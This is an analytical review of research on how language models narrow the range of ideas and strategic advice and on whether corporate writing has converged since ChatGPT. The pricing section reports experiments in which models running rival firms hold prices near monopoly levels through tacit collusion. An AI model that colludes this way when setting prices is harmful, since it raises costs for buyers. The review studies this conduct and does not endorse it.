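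*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung, who had randomly assigned people to work with or without ChatGPT on tasks such as choosing a gift or repurposing a household item. Each person submitted one idea. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reran Lee and Chung's original analysis and obtained the same results, with ChatGPT raising the rated creativity of individual ideas by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

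The loss of variety was clearest when participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a summary from the research centre that Terwiesch co-directs, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". HR Dive reports that every idea from the people who worked without AI was unique, and ChatGPT users produced narrower sets of ideas across five experiments.

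Some participants had used a search engine instead, which is a more realistic alternative to ChatGPT than using nothing. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined web searches with their own thinking produced the most unique concepts of all. Searching the web apparently does not have the same effect as asking a model, at least for toys. (Current assistants search the web themselves, so the contrast may be weaker today.)

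Thinking up a gift or a toy takes a few minutes and has no consequences. Terwiesch and colleagues, who include the three researchers who wrote the reanalysis, acknowledge that Lee and Chung designed their tasks to measure individual creativity and that the tasks were not managerial. A strategist with weeks to spend, company data and a sceptical board might depart much further from what the model proposed.

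One large experiment produced the opposite result. Participants read examples of unusual uses for an object and then wrote their own. The examples included no AI ideas, a few, or many. The human examples came from earlier participants in the same group, so each group built on its own past ideas. In the groups that saw many AI ideas, collective diversity rose and also changed faster. Seeing a few made no clear difference, and individual ideas did not become more creative in either case.

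Several features of this experiment could explain the result:

- **The comparison group was not working in isolation.** People in it read each other's ideas, which can itself draw a group together. AI examples brought in material from outside.
- **Participants had to write their own idea.** In Lee and Chung's experiments, people could ask ChatGPT for an idea and submit it with few changes.
- **The AI ideas were examples among others.** Participants did not all receive one recommendation.

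If ten grocery chains have been copying each other for years, a model might introduce options that none of them had considered. If they had been planning independently and now adopt the model's first suggestion, variety is more likely to fall. A laboratory experiment cannot show which case is more common, because that depends on how firms behave.

### Why the range is narrow

The two leading explanations, both mentioned earlier, are overlapping training text and post-training that rewards typical answers.

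Jiang and colleagues found a plausible mechanism for the effect of post-training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which are programs that grade answers during post-training. The scores matched human ratings less closely when people rated the answers about equally or disagreed about them. If people like two answers equally but the reward model consistently scores one higher, training will make that one more common. Padmakumar and He's result fits this account, since only the post-trained model made essays more alike.

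In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which the narrowing begins. They used two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from several points in post-training. In the first stage, the model learns from example questions and answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and in the third, it is rewarded for answers that a program can verify. The answers were already highly similar after the first stage, and the later stages increased the similarity only modestly. So rewards for typical answers cannot be the main cause, at least in these models.

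The example answers might have taught the model to give uniform answers. To test this, Fortier and colleagues ran a small version of the first stage on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They added 30 examples of metaphors to the training data, none of them about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and then asked the model for metaphors on those five topics. For four of the topics, one metaphor was clearly the most common. The examples had taught the model only a format, so this pattern must have come from elsewhere, presumably pretraining.

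They next tried to change which metaphors the model used by adding one metaphor per topic. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it was the sixth most common, it reached only 1% to 12%. When it was one the model would hardly ever write, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and continued to call time a river in 48% of its answers.

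In the last test, Fortier and colleagues had three models that were pretrained but not post-trained complete the sentence "Time is a…". The completions were varied and odd, including comparisons to rubber bands and worms. The researchers then put an assistant's typical opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", before the same sentence. With that opening, Llama gave "river" in 87% of completions, OLMo gave "thief" in 85%, and Alibaba's Qwen gave "thief" in 76%.

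This suggests that pretraining gives a model strong associations, and that post-training brings them out by making the model behave like an assistant. The evidence doesn't fully separate the two causes, because recent pretraining text contains many conversations with chatbots, and a model may have learned from these how assistants tend to answer. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen, which needed the least prompting.

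The same test shows that models can each have a narrow range of ideas without agreeing with each other. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common comparisons for nostalgia were a time machine, a blanket and a ghost. If the grocery chains' models behaved this way, each might suggest one city more than any other, but their top suggestions would match only on some questions. Overlapping training text is the obvious explanation for the matches, but it is unproven. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text closely, and in a preliminary check, how often a comparison appeared in that text did not predict which comparison a model would use most.

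Varied ideas can also be useless. A pretrained model that compares time to a worm scores well on distance, but few people would want the metaphor. Fortier and colleagues cite research by Shypula and colleagues in which post-trained models outperformed pretrained ones when scored on both quality and variety. Post-training may therefore give a firm more sensible options to choose from, even though it reduces the overall range of ideas.

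Preferences that a model acquires in pretraining may survive when a company customises it. But further training can change them. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in the training data were enough for the Llama model to adopt it. All these training experiments used metaphors, so it is unknown whether a few dozen documents about a chain's own warehouses and customers would shift a recommendation about where to open stores.

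## The strategic and economic leanings that models share

A leaning is a model's tendency to favour one kind of option across many cases. It can push firms in the same direction even when each gets a different answer. If one grocery chain asks about store size, another about own-brand food and a third about staffing, the model may recommend the more upmarket option each time. The advice differs, but it moves all three chains upmarket. A model can also give nearly the same answer to a question every time without having a leaning. If it names Raleigh in nearly every answer to one question but picks small towns as often as large cities elsewhere, it has no general leaning towards large cities.

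Models may also agree on an option because it is good. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions. When Collier asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named an investment named an index fund, which tracks a whole market at low cost. Many human advisers would give the same advice to a stranger who gave no other details, so this agreement is weak evidence of a fault.

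A third possibility is that the form of the question produces the preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered models two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. Most models strongly favoured one label, usually A. To remove this effect, Buchanan and Foster asked every real question twice, swapping the labels the second time, and calculated

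$$\text{preference}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u-\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right),$$

where $\Delta u$ is the log odds of answering A in the first version and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ is the log odds of answering A after the swap. If these are 3 and 1, the model answers A both times, but it has a real preference of 1 for the portfolio that was A first. The other 2 comes from the label.

### Seven either-or choices

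The most direct evidence on strategy comes from Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, an article in Harvard Business Review. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-5 (through OpenAI's programming interface), Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral, which makes seven models from six makers. Each model had to choose between two options in seven areas, and the reported preferences are averages over 50 runs:

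- differentiation (offering something distinctive at a higher price) or commoditisation (selling a standard product at low cost)
- augmentation (using technology to help workers) or automation (using it to replace them)
- long-term or short-term performance
- collaboration or competition with other firms
- exploration of new markets or exploitation of existing ones
- radical or incremental innovation
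- centralised or decentralised authority

The models favoured the same side on most of these choices. They overwhelmingly recommended differentiation, consistently preferred augmentation, and almost always put the long term first. They differed substantially only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT heavily favoured exploration.

Romasanta and colleagues then ran more than 15,000 trials to see whether better prompts would change ChatGPT's answers. They reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. None of these changes lowered the share of answers favouring differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. On the other five choices, the share of favoured answers moved by an average of 22% in either direction. Most of that movement came from reversing the order of the options, which made the favoured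 answer 19% less likely.

In another 15,000 or more trials, ChatGPT advised multinationals, start-ups, banks, hospitals and non-profits, with descriptions that ranged from just the industry to a detailed account. Adding this context changed the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average, again in both directions. This suggests that a chain's own circumstances may do little to separate its advice from its rivals'. However, in the product experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues, giving the model a different invented person each time made its ideas much more varied. Context may change the ideas a model proposes more than it changes which side the model takes in a general dispute.

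The study's 15,000 trials tested only ChatGPT, so it does not show that other companies' models have preferences as firm as ChatGPT's. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026), incorrectly describes the trials as covering all seven models.

Preferences for differentiation and augmentation therefore look like real leanings, at least in ChatGPT. The preference for the long term is less certain, because it was one of the five choices in which the order of the options affected the answer. An order effect might make firms' strategies more varied, since one strategist will write "expand or consolidate" and another "consolidate or expand". It would make strategies converge only if firms listed the options in the same order, as they might if they all used the same planning template.

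When ChatGPT could give open-ended answers, it often recommended pursuing both low cost and distinctiveness. Romasanta and colleagues call this the hybrid trap. They argue that the two require conflicting capabilities and that a firm attempting both may end up "stuck in the middle", as strategy scholars have long warned.

### Why uniform advice may not mean uniform strategy

The open-ended answers suggest that the either-or format produced part of the preference. A strategist is more likely to ask how to compete in Raleigh than to ask for a one-word choice, and would probably get several pages recommending a mix of strategies. If ten chains all get answers like this, their managers still have to decide what to drop, and they may choose differently.

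The wording may also have made one option more appealing. Romasanta and colleagues describe differentiation as a "unique" offer that commands a premium, and the alternative as accepting "price-taker status". Few managers would choose the second option as worded. Walmart and Costco, which the article cites as proof that low cost can win, don't simply accept the market's price. The models might have answered differently if asked about becoming the cheapest grocer in town.

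The study also did not establish which option was right for any of the companies it described. Walmart's success shows that cost leadership is sometimes right, so a model that almost never recommends it is suspect, but one example can't show how often the model was wrong. The study also had no human comparison group. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to online business writing, where writers praise differentiation and collaboration far more than efficient supply chains. But managers read the same writing, and if they already share its preferences, consulting a model would change little.

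Even if ten chains all follow the advice to differentiate, they may become less alike. One could specialise in organic food, another in cooked meals and a third in late opening hours. The risk is that they ask the same model how to differentiate and get overlapping suggestions, as the experiments on product ideas would lead one to expect. No study has yet followed both steps. Augmentation leaves less room for variety, because chains that all decline to automate their checkouts will have similar staffing costs. (Whether a rival would then profit by automating is a question about competition, which the study did not simulate.)

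### Attitudes to risk

Every large investment involves risk, so a shared attitude to risk could affect many kinds of decision at once. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured this attitude in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* by offering models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. In the basic version, the gamble gave 20 tokens (points in a game) half the time and nothing otherwise, so it was worth 10 on average. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it stops choosing the gamble. A model that switches well below 10 is risk-averse, because it accepts lower average winnings in exchange for certainty, and one that switches at about 10 is risk-neutral.

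OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality with each generation. GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure counts as neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the average payoff. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, and GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly reacted to dozens of rewordings. If this is right, models from different makers can agree on a gamble because they do the same calculation. Claude Opus 5, the exception, was more cautious, and its switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

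Neutrality about risk with tokens did not extend to large sums of money. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of the gamble in steps from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 gave up about 8% of the average value for certainty, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24%. A model that gives up 15% would accept a certain $8.5 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. All four were less cautious at $10, while two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral at every amount. A chain that tests a model on small purchases may therefore find it more cautious about opening a new store.

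Five of nine models were also more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own, and none was clearly bolder. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed the largest difference. It switched at 9.60 tokens when deciding for itself and 7.76 when deciding for a person. GPT-5.6 and three others made no distinction.

In more realistic scenarios, the models' answers depended heavily on how the prompt described failure. When it stated a definite consequence, such as a bank being seized, the models answered cautiously, and rewording the rest of the prompt barely changed their answers. When a bad outcome meant only a smaller number, such as lower revenue, small edits could change the answer. A strategist who mentions that lenders will call in the loan if profit falls below a certain level might therefore get firmly cautious advice from several models. However, Mikaelson and colleagues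 warn that choices between lotteries may not predict behaviour in real tasks.

Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all 12 models they tested, from six makers. The models chose between portfolios with different expected returns ($\mu$) and standard deviations ($\sigma$), which measure how widely returns vary. The estimates assume that a model values a portfolio at

$$V=\mu-\beta\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

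where a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. It ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. Offered either a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30% or a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, the first model would take the riskier portfolio and the second the safer one. A leaning that all models share in direction can still produce opposite decisions.

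The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan and Foster used mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o, and made them answer with a single letter, so the models couldn't work through the question first. Comparing average payoffs also can't settle their question, because the return must be weighed against the spread of outcomes.

Attitudes to risk also change between generations of models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to models from the time of GPT-4 and found that newer and larger models had more human-like preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, and the older Claude 2 to only one. The later models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested mostly moved the other way, towards calculation. The two studies used different tests, but a leaning found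 in one generation does not reliably predict the next generation's.

### Patience

There is less evidence on how models weigh present against future rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports models' answers to a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The answers yield a discount rate $k$, and under the usual formula an amount $A$ received after $D$ days is worth $A/(1+kD)$ today. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 8B all had a $k$ of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 today to the models and $43 to the people. The questionnaire sorts respondents into a few brackets, so the identical figures show only that the three models fell into the same bracket.

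This fits the preference for long-term performance, but it matters less to a company than it might appear. A $k$ of 0.0016 implies that a sum received in a year must be about 58% larger to be as attractive as one received today. Few profitable investments return that much, so the models are patient only compared with people answering questions about small sums. A model drawing up an investment plan would presumably use the company's own discount rate.

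### Favoured investments, including AI

Some leanings concern particular products. According to Stanford's business school, models that gave financial advice often named index funds from Vanguard or Fidelity when nobody had asked for a specific product. Recommending index funds may be sound, but naming the same two suppliers sends business to them. The models also recommended less exposure to shares to women than to men, even when their prompts were identical. This kind of leaning makes customers' choices less alike but still moves a whole group in one direction.

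The best evidence that models share a mistaken leaning concerns their preference for AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from nine makers for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of start-ups and fields of study, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. Recommending AI could be good advice in 2026, and asking for the best or most promising options "right now" made that answer more likely. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call this result "prominence" and use "bias" only for two further tests where they could check the answers.

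In the first test, the models estimated salaries for real American jobs, and the researchers matched AI jobs with similar ones outside AI. The models overestimated salaries for the AI jobs by 11% and for the matched jobs by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid just 2.7% more. In the second test, the models overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes awarded, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models erred in the same direction in both tests.

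A grocery chain that asks a language model whether to buy AI software for forecasting demand could get an inflated estimate of the software's benefits, and so could its rivals, even if they used different models. Nobody has yet tested this with business cases. The tendency suits the companies that sell the models, but that isn't evidence that anyone intended it, because enthusiasm for AI is common in the text that models learn from.

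### Prices and quantities

In pricing experiments, the model sets prices rather than giving advice, and its rivals respond. Researchers use these experiments to look for tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four models run four competing firms for 200 rounds. They were the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. Each was told to maximise long-run profit, saw the last 20 rounds of prices, and could not communicate with the others. A unit cost 1.00 to make. The competitive benchmark was 1.33, the Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its price alone, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. Lee measured collusion as

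$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the firms' average profit, $\pi^N$ the profit at the Nash price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1.

| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
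| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Models clearly differ in how readily they collude. GPT's prices kept drifting and often rose so far above the monopoly level that customers left, which hurt both the firms and the buyers. Its negative score therefore does not mean that it competed.

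The effect of mixing models depended on which ones shared a market. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 of its appearances, and Claude at exactly 2.50. Both cut their prices in the early rounds and then mostly stopped reacting, so a market with two Gemini firms tended to settle at a high price. DeepSeek undercut its rivals more readily, and when paired with Gemini it earned more by charging a few cents less. Across all the mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in the single-model markets. Only the market with one model of each kind had solid evidence of a reduction. These results come from one prompt and four inexpensive models, and Lee expects the ranking to become outdated quickly.

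In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found that models, including GPT-4, held back production without communicating. The body of the paper reports prices up to twice the Nash level, while the abstract reports prices 200% above it, which would be three times that level. The models' investments in cutting costs were much closer to the competitive benchmark. When firms differed in size, medium and large ones restricted output, while small ones produced about as much as the benchmark or more. The same disposition can thus lead to different decisions depending on a firm's position in the market. The experiments did not compare mixtures of models from different makers.

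Lee describes two other Cournot experiments. In one, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired small models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. In the other, Lin and colleagues let two firms run by OpenAI models sell two products, and each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. These firms restricted competition by becoming less alike, whereas firms that settled in Lee's markets typically charged the same price to the cent.

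### Leanings common to all makers and leanings of one model

The evidence supports a rough division, with the caveat that the number of makers tested varies.

| Leaning | Makers tested | How widely shared |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation, augmentation, the long term | 6 | Almost every model |
| Overestimating AI | 9 | All 11 models |
| Risk aversion over portfolios | 6 | All 12 models, with nearly fourfold differences in strength |
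| Patience compared with people | 3 | Every model tested, on one questionnaire |
| More caution as sums grow | 5 | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not the two smaller open models |
| More caution on a person's behalf | 8 | Five of nine models |
| Exploration over exploitation | 6 | Differs between models |
| Holding prices high | 4 | Strong in Claude and Gemini, weaker in DeepSeek, unstable in GPT |

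The most widely shared leanings are on subjects where much published text takes the same side, such as the promise of AI or the value of long-term thinking. Overlapping training text is a plausible cause. Pricing depends more on how a model reacts over many rounds, and the makers' different training methods may matter more there. This explanation is a conjecture. Known exceptions include the preference for American brands, which was weaker in DeepSeek than in GPT and Gemini.

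If the division holds, a grocery chain that switches from ChatGPT to Claude should get much the same advice to differentiate itself, but its prices could change if it lets the model set them. Upgrading to a newer version from the same maker can matter as much as switching makers. Claude Opus 5 accepted many of the gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues offered, whereas Opus 5.5 very often refused to answer.

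## What has become more alike in corporate writing and work since ChatGPT

Experiments show what language models suggest, but companies can ignore those suggestions. Field studies look at what people and firms produced once they had access to the models. Most of these studies cover writing, one covers code, and very few examine decisions as large as which city to enter.

### Press releases and annual reports

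AI-assisted text became common in corporate writing within about a year of ChatGPT's release. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed about 24% of the text on Newswire, a press release service, by September 2024. On PRNewswire, which mostly serves larger companies, the share was about 16%. The share was lower in LinkedIn job postings, at 3% to 4% overall in late 2023, though it reached 10% to 15% for some jobs at small firms founded after 2015. The same method produced estimates of up to 3% for text written before ChatGPT's release, so part of each figure is error.

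Liang and colleagues did not compare companies' texts with each other. Research on risk factors, the part of an annual report in which a listed American company explains what could go wrong, comes closer to measuring similarity. Giulia Redigolo and Niccolò Marcarini analysed more than 5 million sentences from these disclosures, covering 2019 to 2024. Redigolo describes the results in Esade's *When AI writes risk* and the Esade podcast *From progress to loss*. The number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. Disclosures with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company.

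The 38% is a relative increase from a baseline that must have been mostly false alarms, since hardly any company could have written its risk factors with a language model in 2019. If the false-alarm rate was 10%, for example, a 38% rise would bring the share of sentences flagged to only about 14%. False alarms on formulaic prose could also explain part of the link between flagged text and missing detail.

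The risk factors that companies disclose were formulaic long before ChatGPT. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a law firm's blog post, quotes research that found "follow the leader" copying between companies and boilerplate that was slow to change even when the facts did. Companies may now be getting their standard wording from language models instead of from earlier filings.

Disclosures can also become more standardised without the companies' risks becoming more similar. One grocery chain may have just signed forty leases in Raleigh while another is about to leave the city, yet both can write that "increased competition may affect our results". Readers then know less about how the two differ.

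Investors seem to have learned less from the AI-heavy disclosures. Trading volumes were lower, price reactions were weaker, and prices took longer to adjust in the minutes after a filing. Redigolo suggests that standard language makes new information harder to spot, or that investors expect to find little and stop reading closely. Small investors, however, traded more after such filings. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* reports that filings in a stronger AI style also drew more searches from small investors. These filings were discussed more online at first, but the difference disappeared within about six weeks.

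### Earnings calls

On an earnings call, managers read prepared remarks about the company's latest results and then answer analysts' questions. *More Than Human*, a paper on calls from 2015 to 2024, links AI-generated language to better-informed investors, the opposite of what Redigolo and Marcarini found for risk factors. Share prices responded more strongly to results, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, and analysts' forecasts were more accurate. These benefits were greater when the chief executive normally spoke unclearly or in an inconsistent tone. The paper uses instrumental variables, which rely on an outside influence on AI use that should not otherwise affect investors, and concludes that the AI text probably caused the improvement.

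In his doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about the same kind of call. He found that share returns were more closely related to the tone of passages that did not resemble AI text than to the tone of those that did. AI-like text became more common in the prepared remarks after GPT-4's release in early 2023, but not in managers' answers to questions.

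The type of document may explain part of the conflict, because editing can remove the one new detail in a risk disclosure but can also make a rambling executive easier to follow. Document type doesn't explain why two studies of calls disagree. They may disagree because *More Than Human* includes calls from as early as 2015, when practically no executive had software that could write a speech. Its measure must therefore partly capture a polished style that some companies had all along.

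These results concern how much investors learn from a call. They are weak evidence about whether competitors' calls have grown more alike, and even weaker evidence about whether their strategies have.

### A petition site that introduced AI in stages

The best causal evidence on similarity comes from outside business. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studies Change.org, where anyone can start a petition. In 2023 the site added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description of the cause. After a trial period, all users in the United States, Britain and Canada had access from 2 October, eleven weeks before users in Australia.

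This delay let the researchers use Australia as a comparison group. They estimated that more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated.

Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%, from 0.240 before the tool existed. Plain verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common in petition titles, but words like "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. The typical petition also grew from 110 words to more than 160. Longer texts can score as more alike, so the extra length may account for part of the increase in similarity.

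The effect on companies' documents could be smaller than the effect on Change.org petitions. Everyone on Change.org used the same model through the same interface, with the same hidden instructions, whereas rival companies write their own prompts. People also chose what to petition about, and the similarity score does not show whether they chose more similar causes or described different causes in more similar terms.

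Raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, by nearly a full standard deviation in each case, but these petitions did not attract more support. The share that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though this drop could be due to chance. Before the tool was introduced, well-written petitions tended to do better than others, but afterwards this relationship weakened or even reversed.

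Corpus and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the tool may improve the prose but not the substance, readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, and people may do less to promote a petition that they barely wrote. The last reason could also apply to companies if managers put less effort into a plan that a model drafted, but nobody has tested that.

### Programs that look alike but work differently

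Wording is easier to separate from substance in computer code than in prose. Burtch collected 61,565 programs that 28,926 people had made public in 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The contests were on Kaggle, a website where people write programs to make predictions from the same data, often for prize money. Everyone in a contest is solving the same problem, so differences between their programs reflect their choices more than their topics.

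One small choice has become almost universal. Programs that use random numbers often set a "seed", which ensures that anyone who reruns the program gets the same result. Almost any number will do. Many programmers use 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and when ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used it. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT, and it rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 for the later period, but in his regression that is the amount by which the monthly rise increased.)

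Burtch then removed the seeds so that they could not affect the result, and compared whole programs within each contest using the measure that responds to wording and the embedding that responds to method. The table shows how the monthly trend changed after ChatGPT's release, with the range of changes compatible with the data.

| Measure | Level expected at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval |
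|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, wording | 0.777 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Average distance, approach | 0.556 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Effective rank, wording | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Effective rank, approach | 25.2 | 0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

The wording became more alike on both measures, but neither shows a clear change in approach. Burtch therefore concludes that contestants express their solutions more uniformly while still solving the problems in different ways.

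The average distances alone would not justify that conclusion, because the interval for approach includes a fall of 0.0021 a month, which is steeper than the fall Burtch estimated for wording. Effective rank gives firmer support, because even at the lower end of its interval, the rank for approach would have dropped by only about 0.8, from 25.2, in three and a half years.

The same pattern appears among people who had already competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers did not cause it. By the first half of 2026, the average distance between these returning contestants and other contestants had fallen by 0.032 in wording, but by only 0.002 in approach.

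To connect the change more directly with AI, Burtch trained a classifier to recognise comments written by a language model. It flagged about 1% of programs before ChatGPT and 17% by mid-2026. The second figure probably understates AI use, because contestants can delete or rewrite the comments. When the share of flagged programs in a contest was ten percentage points higher, the programs were on average 0.017 closer in wording and 0.009 closer in approach. Both differences are statistically significant, so heavier AI use was associated with slightly more similar approaches, although effective rank showed no clear link. I therefore read the study as evidence that approaches converged much less than wording, but it doesn't prove that they didn't converge at all.

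Contestants also choose which programs to publish, and those with a chance at a prize have a reason to keep theirs private. Burtch found no change in publication rates around ChatGPT's release. He also excluded programs that people had openly copied from others.

Similar programs may fail together. During a contest, Kaggle ranks programs on one part of the test data, then decides the final ranking on another part that contestants can't see. A program tuned too closely to the first part will do worse on the second. Across 129 contests, those with more similar programs had larger drops on average, and severe drops were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar programs. But a typical contest with similar programs did no worse than a typical contest with varied ones. Similarity differed mostly because the contests set different tasks, not because it changed over time, so the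 result does not show that AI caused any of the drops.

### Choices people delegate and choices they keep

Burtch attributes the convergence to choices that people leave to the model. A contestant may tell an AI assistant which prediction method to use but not mention the seed, variable names or how to load the data. The assistant fills these in, usually with the same defaults for everyone.

The programs changed as one would expect from this account. Names of variables and libraries became more alike, as did the commands for loading data and drawing charts, but the commands that call machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch did not see anyone's prompts, so he had to infer what people delegated from what converged. Incentives could produce the same pattern even if people delegated all these parts equally, because contestants can win with an unusual method but not with unusual variable names.

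Irons's result for earnings calls also fits the account. Managers can have AI draft their prepared remarks, but they must answer most questions themselves. This is also a weak test, since they would struggle to consult a model while answering even if they wanted to.

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, an experiment with a real business problem. In it, 1,053 first-year students at a European university had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how the university's merchandise shop could reach more alumni. Some had ChatGPT, some had a short lesson in causal reasoning, some had both, and the rest had neither.

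Access to ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.1 without it. It also brought the students' advice closer to that of three experts. But the students' main ideas did not become measurably more alike. The lesson in causal reasoning made these ideas more varied, with or without ChatGPT. Burtch cites the experiment as support for his account because, in his view, students had ChatGPT polish their answers but came up with the ideas themselves.

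The results only partly support that reading. About half of ChatGPT's effect on scores remained after Asirvatham and colleagues accounted for writing style, reasoning, and the number and variety of ideas. They conclude that the model improved the substance of the advice as well as its presentation. If so, students delegated some of the substance too, and their ideas still did not converge.

It is also odd that the answers moved closer to the same three experts without moving closer to each other. The measures may explain this, because the researchers compared whole texts with the experts' advice but only main ideas with one another. They also assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and only three classes had ChatGPT without the lesson, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of variety. (Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI.)

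In the toy-invention experiment described earlier, ChatGPT users' ideas did converge. People inventing a toy from a brick and a fan have little to draw on, whereas the students knew their own university and probably had opinions about its shop. Managers know their companies much better than that, and this knowledge should help them keep their own ideas if they choose to use it.

Raters also gave lower marks to advice that was far from the usual answers. A company that scores proposals against a standard checklist could have the same problem, because managers would score higher by submitting the conventional plan, whether or not a model wrote it.

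### What boards might delegate

Companies have begun to delegate more of their writing to AI. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI to draft their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit. ON Semiconductor's finance chief said the company was reaching the point of "Write the whole section for me."

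By Burtch's account, such filings should become more alike, but the strategies they describe need not if managers choose a strategy before asking a language model for a draft.

What the account predicts for the ten grocery chains depends on the step at which each board hands over the work:

- **The memo.** Each board chooses a city and has a model write up the reasons. The memos become more alike, but the cities do not.
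- **The shortlist.** Each board asks a model for five cities and picks one. If all ten receive the same list, the effective number of cities can't exceed five, however independently the directors vote.
- **The recommendation.** Each board asks for the best city and approves the answer. The choices become about as uniform as the model's answers.

In the second case, many boards would say they made the decision themselves, so a survey about who makes the final decision would miss much of the effect.

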